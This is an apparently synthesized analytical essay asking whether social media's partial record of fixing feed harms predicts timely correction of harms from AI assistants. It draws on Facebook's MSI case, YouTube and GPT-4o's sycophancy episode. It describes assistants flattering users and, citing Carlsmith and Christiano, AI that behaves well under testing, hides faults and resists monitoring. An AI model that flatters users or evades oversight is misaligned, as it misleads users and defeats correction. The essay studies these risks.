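# Whether social media's correction record predicts correction of harms from AI assistants

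## How feeds and AI assistants are optimized, and what is being compared

A feed is the stream of posts or videos that a social media product selects and orders for each user, such as Facebook's News Feed, TikTok's For You page or the YouTube homepage. In the 2000s most feeds showed what a user's friends and followed accounts had posted, roughly newest first. Over the 2010s the large platforms moved to engagement ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that the user will click, watch, react, comment or share. An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational product built on a language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Assistants compose answers rather than select other people's posts, but companies tune both products partly using proxies for what is good for users. These proxies are mostly clicks, reactions and viewing time for feeds, and can include ratings and return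 visits for assistants.

Engagement on social media is easy to measure but only loosely related to what is good for users. Critics attribute much harm to that gap, including compulsive use, the spread of false claims and distress among teenagers. Companies later reduced some of this harm, partly on their own initiative and partly under pressure from the public, courts and legislators. The question is whether this partial record makes it likely that companies will also correct the harms of AI assistants, and do so before people and institutions depend on the assistants too heavily for correction to be practical.

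### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

A large platform may hold millions of items that it could show to a given user. According to Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, automated moderation first removes prohibited material, and a cheap, rough model then cuts the remainder to around 500 candidate posts. Only the candidates go through the expensive step, ranking. For each of them, machine-learning models trained on past behaviour estimate the probability that this user will like the post, comment on it, share it and so on. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

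Score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + w₃ × P(action 3) + …

It then sorts the candidates by score, usually with a final adjustment so that one author or topic does not fill the screen. The formula that X (2026), formerly Twitter, publishes for its For You feed has this form. It covers 15 predicted actions, with negative weights for blocking, muting or reporting an author, so a post ranks lower if the user seems likely to do any of these.

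Changing a single weight can change which post ranks first. Suppose a platform is ranking the photo and the election post below for a user, and gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a reshare 30. The photo scores 1 × 0.30 + 10 × 0.05 + 30 × 0.002 = 0.86, and the election post ranks first with 1.38. If the platform changes only the reshare weight, cutting it to 1.5, the photo ranks first.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(reshare) | Score with reshare weight 30 | Score with reshare weight 1.5 |
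|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a friend's new baby | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.86 | 0.803 |
| Angry post about an election | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.38 | 0.525 |

The order flips at a reshare weight of about 11.4, with no change in the posts or the user's tastes. The probabilities here are invented and on the high side. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms. The two reshare weights are real ones from Facebook, which once gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like and cut that to 1.5 times in 2020.

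People usually choose these weights. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) describes employees setting them using judgement, user surveys and A/B tests, in which a company gives randomly chosen users a changed product and compares them with users of the old one. Thorburn and colleagues note that some platforms instead let software pick the weights that most improve a single overriding measure, such as retention, and that some fit the weights to each user.

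The weights given to different kinds of engagement also change. In 2023, a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, so a reply counted for 54 likes, according to a Twitter document discussed in CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that Twitter had already revised the published file once. In X's 2026 code, a reply counts for 10 likes, according to one developer's reading in the JOPR blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because the prediction models may well have changed too.

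JOPR also explains that these weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities of taking each action. In that code, a report has a weight of −234 and a like 0.5, which people have commonly misread to mean that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that they need a huge weight to have any effect.

No real platform ranks on engagement alone. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified formula in which a like counts 1, a comment 3 and a share 10. The platform then subtracts 7 times the probability that the item is low-quality news and 10 times the probability that it is clickbait. A company that wants to reduce a harm can therefore remove the offending posts, add a penalty, or change what it rewards.

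Engagement is still central to how feeds are optimized, and Narayanan gives a practical reason. A platform may want advertising revenue, contented users or even a healthier public debate, but none of these goals helps it decide which post to show one person right now. Engagement does, because it gives feedback on every post. It also suits the business. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) points out that on a platform funded by advertising, more time spent means more ads sold and more data for targeting them.

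### How an assistant gets its behaviour

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage, but it has no settled way of answering a person until later stages of training give it one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these later stages for ChatGPT in unusually concrete terms.

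The developer first fine-tunes the base model on good responses that people or earlier models have written. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is called the reward signal, and in practice there are several. The signals OpenAI lists are whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its Model Spec (its published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like them. The signals and their relative weights shape the resulting model, so a developer of assistants faces much the same problem as the Facebook engineer with the reshare weight.

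Before release, OpenAI runs the candidate model through fixed test sets and safety evaluations, has experienced staff talk to it, and then gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test. In that test, the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers users prefer, and usage patterns.

User approval can enter this process at several points. In fine-tuning, the example answers reflect the taste of whoever writes or picks them, which is at most an indirect guide to what users will like. Approval has a much more direct effect in reinforcement learning, because training pushes the model towards whatever earns a good rating, whether from a hired rater or from a customer pressing a button. A/B tests influence which version the company ships, without changing the model itself. But a company that ships the better-liked version at every update is optimizing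 for approval, and one that ships the more heavily used version is optimizing for usage, even if no ratings or usage data ever enter training.

Developers differ in how much they use user feedback, and a developer's practice can change. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward signal. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reprints comments by Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who said that the company had never added such a reward before and that he thought including thumbs data at all was risky. So it would be wrong to assume that every assistant is optimized for approval the way a feed is optimized for clicks. But a developer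 that leaves thumbs data out of training may still consider it when deciding what to release.

To undo a mistake in a feed, an engineer can edit a ranking weight, and the change takes effect the next time the feed is ranked. An assistant's reward weights apply during training, before its release, so changing their effect means training again or going back to an older model. The developer can also rewrite the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, which is a faster but shallower fix.

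### Terms for the comparison

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system is optimized for in place of what its makers or users actually want. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012 and got many misleading thumbnails, because clicks reflect the appeal of the thumbnail more than the quality of the video. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that such failures can happen without bad intent. Quick, emotional reactions are frequent and easy to predict, so a system that learns from behaviour learns mostly from those, and then shows people more of what provokes them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* provides some direct evidence that what a ranking optimizes can differ from what users want. It found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's ranking selected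 for them.

A correction is a change to the product that reduces a harm and stays in place. For example, a platform has made a correction if it lowers its reshare weight, false stories then reach fewer people, and the weight is still low two years later. Neither a press release nor an optional setting by itself counts. The standard is deliberately demanding because companies announce many more fixes than they keep. But a correction need not repair the harm a product has already done. The Knight-Georgetown Institute warns that some harms to institutions have knock-on effects that a better design cannot undo.

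The correction lag is the time from the start of a harm to its correction. It has four parts: detection, attribution, decision and repair. Suppose a change to a feed's ranking in January starts to spread dangerous diet advice. Staff notice the harm in June, trace it to the ranking change in October, agree on a fix in December and ship it the following March. The lag is fourteen months, and repair accounts for only three of them.

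Attribution means showing that a particular product or design choice caused a harm. For instance, a company could attribute lost sleep to its night-time notifications by withholding them from a random tenth of users for a year and finding that those users sleep better.

A product is entrenched when users, firms or institutions depend on it so much that changing it is very costly. A hospital that has built its record-keeping around one assistant, and has laid off the staff who used to do the work, can no longer switch the assistant off over a fault that would have led the hospital to drop it during the trial period. Correction may still be possible after entrenchment, but it costs much more.

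### Acute and cumulative harm

Acute harm comes from an identifiable event, such as a video that encourages self-harm or an assistant's answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. Cumulative harm builds up over many interactions, each acceptable on its own, and can't be traced to any one of them. A teenager may lose sleep after watching many videos, or a man may stop asking his friends for advice after many agreeable answers from an assistant. The Knight-Georgetown Institute makes a similar distinction for feeds between exposure to a harmful item and a pattern of use that harms the user even if no single item is objectionable.

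The distinction matters because the standard A/B test is much better at measuring short-run effects than long-run ones. Narayanan describes a user who enjoys an app for six months, then quits because she concludes that it has done her no lasting good. The company will have made many changes in those months, and it can't tell which of them drove her away unless it ran a test for the whole period, which companies seldom do. Longer tests have sometimes reversed the short-run result. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

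Even a long test can miss harms to society as a whole. If a feed degrades public debate, it does so for the control group too, and for people who have never opened the app. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to exempt a group of users from design changes for twelve months or more and to publish the results. This would help detect slow harms to individuals, but would be less useful for collective harms.

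Researchers disagree about how much harm of either sort feeds have done. Lerman thinks the damage is real and structural, but grants that the causal effect of social media on mental health remains debated. Studies do consistently find that heavier use and poorer mental health go together. If the harm was small, slow repair may only mean that there was little to repair, and the episode is a poor guide to what companies would do about something serious. If the harm was large, the years of delay allowed serious damage to continue. It is easier to establish how quickly a company fixed one known fault than how much harm feeds did in total.

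### Four differences to weigh

Speed of iteration is how quickly a company can make and release changes to its product. Platforms adjust ranking weights often, and OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year in ChatGPT. Faster releases can bring either fixes or new faults to users sooner.

Visibility and attribution concern who can see a harm and connect it to the product. Outsiders can see many of the posts that circulate on a feed, but they usually cannot find out who saw them or why. Usually only the user and the company can see an assistant's conversations, and the company may have a full written record of what the assistant told the user.

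Personalization means using a person's behaviour or words to adapt what a product shows or says to them. Feeds rely mainly on behaviour. Narayanan estimates that using TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves a record of one person's reactions to more than half a million videos. Assistants rely on what people type, sometimes with a memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier.

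Maturity of regulation means how far lawmakers, regulators and courts have got in writing and enforcing rules for a product. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers feeds, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks from their design, with fines of up to 6% of global turnover. It took effect for the largest platforms in 2023, more than a decade after Facebook began ranking its feed.

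## Theoretical arguments for and against expecting correction in time

People who expect companies to correct the harms of assistants in time usually reason from how other products improved. Their argument has four premises:

1. Harms become visible to users, journalists, researchers or the company.
2. Users and business customers object, which costs the company money or reputation.
3. The company changes the product, or a government makes it do so.
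4. The change is cheap and quick enough to arrive before people depend too heavily on the product.

The argument requires all four premises to be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true is only 41% (0.8⁴). The chance of correction would be somewhat higher, since a company can also fix a fault that no customer has complained about.

### Slow adoption and time to adapt

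The fullest recent version of this optimism is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity or the internet, will be transformative but will spread slowly enough for people and institutions to adapt. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from adopting those products, and argue that most benefits and harms arise only with adoption. Adoption takes time because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their factories around it. Adoption is slower still where mistakes have serious consequences, because organisations want to see a system perform reliably in less important jobs first.

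Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of markets rewarding safety is the self-driving car. Waymo was cautious and had the best safety record of the four companies they compare. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause these commercial failures. The optimist's premises all hold in this case, since a crash is visible, everyone knows whose car it was, and a regulator can take the company's cars off the road.

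They contrast transport with social media, where they write that market forces were arguably too weak to align the platforms' revenue with the public good and regulators were slow to act. One reason they give is that it is extremely hard to attribute harms to social media, and even the research remains contested. Another is that societies have had over a century to decide what they expect of transport safety, and in the early decades of the car few people thought safety was the manufacturer's job. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so they offer no general assurance that markets will correct assistants.

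The acute harms of AI assistants are more like transport accidents than their cumulative harms are, because a transcript shows which product gave the dangerous answer and when. Cumulative harms, such as the effects of a year of flattery, have no single event comparable to a crash.

Slow adoption also gives less protection against a personal assistant than against AI in a hospital. A hospital has to buy the system, test it and retrain its staff, whereas a woman who wants to ask ChatGPT whether to leave her husband needs only a phone. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The share of work hours is a sensible measure of economic impact but a poor measure of influence on private decisions, which a single conversation may settle. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay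 for the same institute, applies the argument about slow diffusion to labour markets and makes its argument about safety separately.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that some harms of sycophancy surprised most observers. These include "AI psychosis", a loose name for delusions that develop or deepen during long use of a chatbot. They conclude that policymakers must be ready to react to unforeseen effects, an approach they call resilience. Preparations include compulsory reporting of harmful incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. Their optimism therefore depends partly on governments following this advice. A review in the legal journal Jotwell adds that their argument does not extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

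### When fixes chase a measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason to doubt that early success will last. He starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone can use trial and error to find messages that get Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it favours goals that are easy to measure.

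At first, people notice when a proxy goes wrong, improve it and add rules against the worst abuses. Eventually the systems become too complex for people to repair by reasoning unaided, so they hand the repairs to a process of trial and error, which has a measurable objective of its own. For example, a police force optimized to reduce complaints may end up suppressing complaints and hiding its failures, and the reform meant to stop this may itself be judged by how safe people say they feel.

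The same could happen with a flattering assistant. Suppose a company writes a test of 500 questions, each containing a factual mistake, and counts how often the assistant agrees with the mistake. Engineers retrain the model until the rate drops from 40% to 5%. The assistant now corrects wrong dates but still praises bad business plans, because the test contained none. If the company judges the repair only by this test, it will think the problem is solved. It can add business plans to the next test, and each such round does help. Christiano worries about the later stage, when no employee can keep up and the company relies on another AI system, also trained on something measurable, to write the tests and grade the answers.

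Christiano and the optimists both expect early fixes to work, so a record of successful fixes to social media feeds would not favour either view. The trend across fixes is more informative. If later fixes take longer or achieve less than earlier ones as products become more complex, that favours Christiano's view.

His argument is hard to test, because he gives no date for the turn and in his account there may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. It also has less force for as long as companies can check their repairs with measures they do not optimize, such as interviews with users a year later. Narayanan and Kapoor reply more directly that a system which pursued a badly specified goal would fail in minor jobs and never get important ones. This is persuasive for their example of a robot that steals paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly, but less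 persuasive for flattery, which can do well in trials because users like it.

*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), takes a harsher view of patching. It argues that laboratories retrain a model until bad behaviour becomes rare, without ever finding out what went wrong inside it, and cites the fact that sycophancy was still a problem in August 2025. This standard is stricter than correction requires. A lasting reduction is a correction even if some of the behaviour remains, and a developer can trace a fault to a change in training without understanding the model's internal workings. But a repair made without that understanding gives less assurance about the next model.

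### Warning shots, with and without power-seeking

Philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) examines a more extreme danger, that AI systems able to plan and understand their own situation could seek power nobody meant them to have and permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith first put the chance of this happening by 2070 at about 5%, and later at more than 10%.

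He discusses warning shots, smaller failures that alert people before a catastrophic one. He would rather they come early, because that leaves more time for research and decisions. He doubts they are enough, since attention does not guarantee a solution to a hard problem. Some may also come late, because some failures can appear only in fairly sophisticated systems. For example, a model that behaves well in testing while planning to seek power after release must understand the difference between testing and release.

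Further reasons for doubt appear in two summaries of his argument, in the Alignment Newsletter and on the Effective Altruism Forum. Several apply to an ordinary assistant that flatters its users and has no goals of its own.

| Why correction may fail | Does it assume a power-seeking model? | Equivalent for a flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Much more capable systems may follow soon after the first serious failure | No | A new model replaces the faulty one before anyone has understood the fault |
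| Attention may not produce a solution | No | Everyone knows about sycophancy, but no one can fully remove it |
| The pressures that led to release also discourage repair | No | Users like the flattery, so removing it may cost usage |
| A fix has to keep working as models become more capable | No | A patch for one version fails on the next |
| The system hides its faults and resists monitoring | Yes | None |
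| People need power comparable to the system's in order to correct it | Yes | None: the developer can withdraw the model |

Christiano raises a related problem in the second half of his post, which assumes systems that seek influence. If people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one and so not prepare for a large one. A milder version can occur without such systems. A company that quickly patches every embarrassing answer may prevent the scandal that would have led to a law, and the slow harms the law would have covered then continue.

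### Incentives that survive a repair

Even a good repair may leave the cause of a fault in place. Lange (2026) makes this case in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* using the law of fiduciaries, people such as trustees who make decisions on someone else's behalf and must put that person's interests first. He argues that an assistant's developer takes on this role when people use the product over months. The developer controls the assistant's training, memory and personality, and users can't inspect those choices. The product also presents itself as acting for the user, which invites reliance.

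A developer that profits from engagement has a conflict of interest whenever engagement and the user's welfare diverge. Correcting the assistant's behaviour, for example by retraining a flattering model, does not remove the conflict, because the developer still profits from engagement and still decides how the next model will behave. Lange compares the developer to a trustee who puts the trust's money into her own venture. The trustee has breached her duty even if the investment pays off, because the basis of her decision was wrong.

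He thinks feedback that tracks real benefit to the user does not create the conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect proxy for that benefit, and relying on them is at first only a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the proxy is failing and does not fix it because that would reduce engagement. Metrics tied to retention or revenue create the conflict outright.

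Under fiduciary law, the developer would have to eliminate the conflict if possible and otherwise neutralise it, for instance by separating engagement staff from those who design the assistant's behaviour and by opening its training to independent review. If neither is possible, the conflicted activity has to stop. Lange expects neutralising the conflict to be harder for AI developers than for financial advisers, because an assistant's engagement metric is closely tied to what the developer optimises, while an adviser's commission is separate from her advice.

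This argument is about what developers owe users, so it can't show that harm will return. A developer with a conflict of interest may still make good decisions, and the conflict is smaller if the developer keeps usage data out of both training and release decisions. But the argument gives a reason to check the record of social media feeds for faults that come back in a new form while the commercial pressure stays the same. In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) raises a similar worry about repairs in general, and compares some of them to a painkiller that lets a patient carry on while an injury gets worse.

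Schneier and Sanders's *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024) also looks at incentives, and lists five traits that AI shares with social media:

- **Advertising.** People learn to scroll past the ads in search results, but they can't easily tell whether a chatbot recommends a product because it is good or because the seller paid.
- **Surveillance.** Advertising rewards companies for collecting personal data, and people may tell an assistant more than they would ever type into a search engine.
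- **Virality.** Feeds spread outrage and falsehood, and AI makes both cheaper to produce.
- **Lock-in.** People stay on Facebook because their friends are there. They may stay with an assistant because it knows them well, or because they think of it as a friend.
- **Monopolization.** A few firms come to dominate and have little reason to limit the harm they do.

Of these traits, lock-in and monopolization matter more for correction than virality does. Virality is mainly a problem with AI-written posts on social media, since an assistant's answer usually reaches one person. Lock-in and monopolization weaken the pressure to correct harms, because a company loses less by ignoring complaints if its users have nowhere else to go.

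Schneier and Sanders nevertheless believe it is not too late, because this time people know what is coming. The later surprise over sycophancy is evidence against this view. Experience with social media feeds gave them a good general warning, and they foresaw that people would treat chatbots as friends and trust them too much. But their list does not include flattery, which was one of the first serious harms specific to assistants.

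### A race between correction and entrenchment

The British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. When cars were new, a British royal commission thought their most serious problem was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Because harms are so hard to foresee, Collingridge advised choosing options that would be easy to reverse.

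Software is a partial exception to the dilemma. Facebook cut the ranking weight of reshares in 2020, long after many people had come to depend on the site. The ease of correction therefore depends on how entrenched the harmful feature is, not only on how entrenched the product is. A ranking weight may stay easy to change for decades, while a business model built on high engagement does not. A chatbot personality that users have grown fond of can also become hard to change, and correcting it can itself harm people who rely on it heavily. Lange cites research on the companion chatbot Replika, which found that the share of posts about mental health in a user community rose roughly fivefold after an update changed the chatbot's behaviour without notice.

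A simple model brings these arguments together. Counting from the start of the harm, correction comes in time if

detection + attribution + decision + repair < time to entrenchment

Narayanan and Kapoor think there is a long time available for correction, at least for important uses of AI inside organisations. Schneier and Sanders give reasons why that time may be short for personal assistants. Christiano expects correction to take longer and longer until harms can no longer be detected, and the conflict of interest that Lange describes would slow the decision to correct them.

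Faster software releases shorten only the time the repair takes. In the earlier diet-advice example, the lag would still have been eleven months if the repair had been instant. How long real corrections took has to be established from the case histories, and from the legal record where laws forced the change.

A shorter lag also need not mean much less harm. Total harm depends on how many people the product reaches:

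Total harm = users × share harmed × duration

The two products below are hypothetical. Each harms 0.1% of its users at any given time until the company fixes the fault.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 200 million | 1 billion |
| People harmed at any time | 200,000 | 1 million |
| Weeks until the fix | 150 | 20 |
| Person-weeks of harm | 30 million | 20 million |

Product B's company corrects harms 7.5 times faster than Product A's, in 20 weeks rather than 150. But B has five times as many users, so its total harm is only a third lower. If B's fix took 30 weeks, the two products would do equal harm. A correction is in time if it comes before the product becomes entrenched, however much harm has already been done. If A became entrenched after 200 weeks and B after 15, only A's correction would be in time, even though A did more harm before its fix.

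The example leaves out growth and severity. If a harmful product gains users at a steady rate from zero, total harm rises with the square of the lag, so halving the lag cuts the harm by three quarters. Speed then matters much more than it does in the table. Counting harm in person-weeks also treats a week of mild distraction the same as a week of psychosis, and a later fix doesn't help someone who has already lost their savings.

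### How much one precedent can support

Social media's record predicts correction of harms from AI assistants only if the causes of correction, and not just the causes of harm, are also present for assistants. If platforms acted because journalists could collect harmful posts from public pages, that cause is weaker for assistants, whose conversations are private. If platforms acted because engineers could change a ranking weight in an afternoon, theprediction depends on how nearly an assistant's developer can match that speed and ease.

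Feeds also count as only one case, because the platforms copied one another and faced the same advertisers, newspapers and laws. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from very few cases, shows how weak this evidence is. The rule starts by treating every possible rate at which industries correct such harms in time, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. After one industry succeeds, the estimated chance for the next is 67%, but the underlying rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 16% to 99% (a 95% range). Seven successes in ten independent industries would give the same 67%, with a range of 39% to 89%. Whether feeds count as a success is disputed, and counting them as a failure would lower the one-industry estimate to 33%, making timely correction less likely than not.

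Older industries could provide more cases. Narayanan and Kapoor name American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and aviation, in which companies competed at the expense of safety until regulation made them bear the cost. But these cases are well known partly because regulation eventually worked, and many of the dangers were acute, such as fires, explosions and crashes. They are therefore a better guide to whether companies will correct an AI assistant that gives lethal answers than one that flatters its users for years.

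Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no useful reference class, or set of similar past events, for estimating the probability of AI risks. They still expect AI to follow the usual patterns of past technologies unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. The forum essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies.

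Individual faults provide more evidence than whole industries do. A single platform may have dealt with dozens of faults, and researchers can sometimes establish when each began, when staff noticed it and whether the fix lasted. Ten fixes at one company are still weaker evidence than ten fixes at ten companies, because one company's fixes are all made under the same managers and business model.

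## Case histories: how fast known faults were fixed and whether the fixes lasted

The faults in Facebook's 2018 ranking formula, YouTube's recommendations and OpenAI's GPT-4o are among the best documented in products of this kind. Most of what outsiders know about the Facebook case comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress in 2021. YouTube and OpenAI published their own accounts, which are probably more favorable to the companies, although outside researchers have checked YouTube's main figure.

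### Facebook's points for interaction

In 2017, Facebook's users began to comment, like and reshare less, and its data scientists never worked out why. The company responded in January 2018 by ranking the News Feed for "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a score that gave each post points for the interactions it prompted between people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a less public motive in the documents: the company feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

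Staff had little more than a month to choose the points. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, they asked over 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also looked at experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how many further posts people would write. They settled on these points for the first half of 2018:

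| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook treated a comment of about five different words as long enough to be significant, which earned it 30 points. It then adjusted the points for how close the two people were, multiplying by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's five-word comment therefore earned 9 points (30 × 0.3), whether it was insulting or kind, while a stranger's like earned 0.3.

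Posts that start arguments get many comments, so publishers and politicians now had a reason to write them. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things white people say, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. One Polish party told Facebook's researchers that the new formula had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%.

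These witnesses had their own interests. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its attacks on opponents. Outside statistics are not much better evidence. A security firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43%, but the rise came over the fifteen months after the Catalan clashes of autumn 2017, which would have raised tempers anyway. A Facebook spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Facebook's own tests are stronger evidence because the company changed the ranking and observed the results.

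Warnings began before the launch, when one employee asked in late 2017 whether giving emojis five times the weight of a like would favour controversial posts, and colleagues replied that it might. In the summer of 2018, company surveys found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. That November a researcher found that BuzzFeed links got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and a check of 13 other publishers and sites showed the problem went well beyond BuzzFeed. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse or low-quality news.

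Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight from 5 to 4 in 2018, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. In 2019 the company at the last moment dropped a proposal for a further cut. It lowered the weight to 1.5 in 2020, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, and then to zero in a revision that staff scheduled for about 1 October that year.

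Staff had good reason to hesitate. Some did not want Facebook to rule that one emotion was worth less than another, and people also react angrily to accurate news, such as reports of a massacre. But concern about publicity played a part in the final decision, even though no journalist had yet seen the formula. Metz quotes a planning document from July 2020 in which staff chose a weight of zero over 0.5 after discussing with the communications team which would be easier to defend publicly.

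Facebook cut the weight to zero almost 33 months after launch, and very little of that time was spent on the fix itself. Staff announced the final change internally on 15 September 2020, about two weeks before it was due. Facebook seems to have gained little by waiting. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that the company's data scientists found users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence after the change, and were just as active as before. The weight was still zero in October 2021, when the story became public.

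While the weight stayed high, Facebook tried to limit the damage by penalizing suspect posts, usually by halving their scores. This pushed most of them far down the feed, but a few had scores as high as a billion, and even half of that ranked above everything else available. A lower weight avoids this problem because it stops scores from getting so high.

A related fault took longer to fix. The formula also gave a post credit for the comments and shares it was likely to get further down a chain of reshares, often from people who had never followed its author. In April 2019, a data scientist proposed limiting these "deep reshares". In early tests, reducing the credit for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it. She told colleagues that he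 was open to a test but would not launch the wider change if it meant a material loss of MSI.

Facebook took a broader step in August 2021, 43 months after the launch of MSI, when it said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. By then users had said in surveys that they wanted less politics, and critics had blamed the company for its part in the events leading up to the 6 January attack on the US Capitol.

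Meta, Facebook's parent company, later reversed this reduction in political content. In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (January 2025), Meta announced that it would again rank political posts from accounts people follow much like any other post, using signals such as likes and views, and would recommend more political content to people who seemed to want it. It called the reduction too blunt. Some users may well agree, and the announcement doesn't show that the old harms returned. But the restriction had lasted about 41 months, slightly less than Facebook took to introduce it.

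Facebook could act much faster when the formula hurt its business. In April 2018 it found that MSI was reducing daily users of its Android app in India. By the end of September, about five months later, it had identified 11 countries for a different mix of MSI and recommended video, Metz reports. The formula was the same, and presumably many of the engineers were too. Some of the difference in speed may come from measurement rather than motive, since a daily count shows lost users but not the effect of an angrier feed on politics. That explanation is weaker after 2019, when staff had confirmed the link between angry reactions and bad content.

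None of these changes ended engagement ranking. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a May 2018 presentation in which an employee noted that usage drops immediately wherever Facebook turns ranking off. The same employee thought ranking discouraged people from sharing personal posts, and the decline in personal sharing was one of those MSI was meant to reverse.

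### YouTube's successive measures

YouTube has replaced its main proxy more than once. It first replaced clicks with watch time, measured across the whole viewing session rather than only the next video. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) announced the move towards videos that people actually watched. YouTube later recalled that views fell by 20% immediately after the change.

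The company could accept that fall because total viewing time rose immediately. YouTube also told video makers that more watching would bring them more revenue. The switch is therefore good evidence that a platform will give up a proxy that users dislike when a better one is also more profitable, but weaker evidence that it will accept a loss to protect its users.

*YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that critics inside and outside YouTube said watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. In 2016 YouTube changed its recommendation system to "focus on satisfaction", which it estimated from viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019 it was also developing a measure called quality watch time, but had not decided how to define quality. *“Nutritious and Delicious.” Inside YouTube’s Early, Failed Attempt To Recommend Videos* (Kantrowitz, 2022)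 reports that an earlier attempt to recommend videos on quality as well as engagement failed well before the public turned against social media.

Asking viewers whether they are satisfied works for dull or misleading videos but not as well for extremist channels, because the people who watch them tend to like them. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw that the latest videos from one channel, which critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Opponents can also distort the measure by organising mass dislikes.

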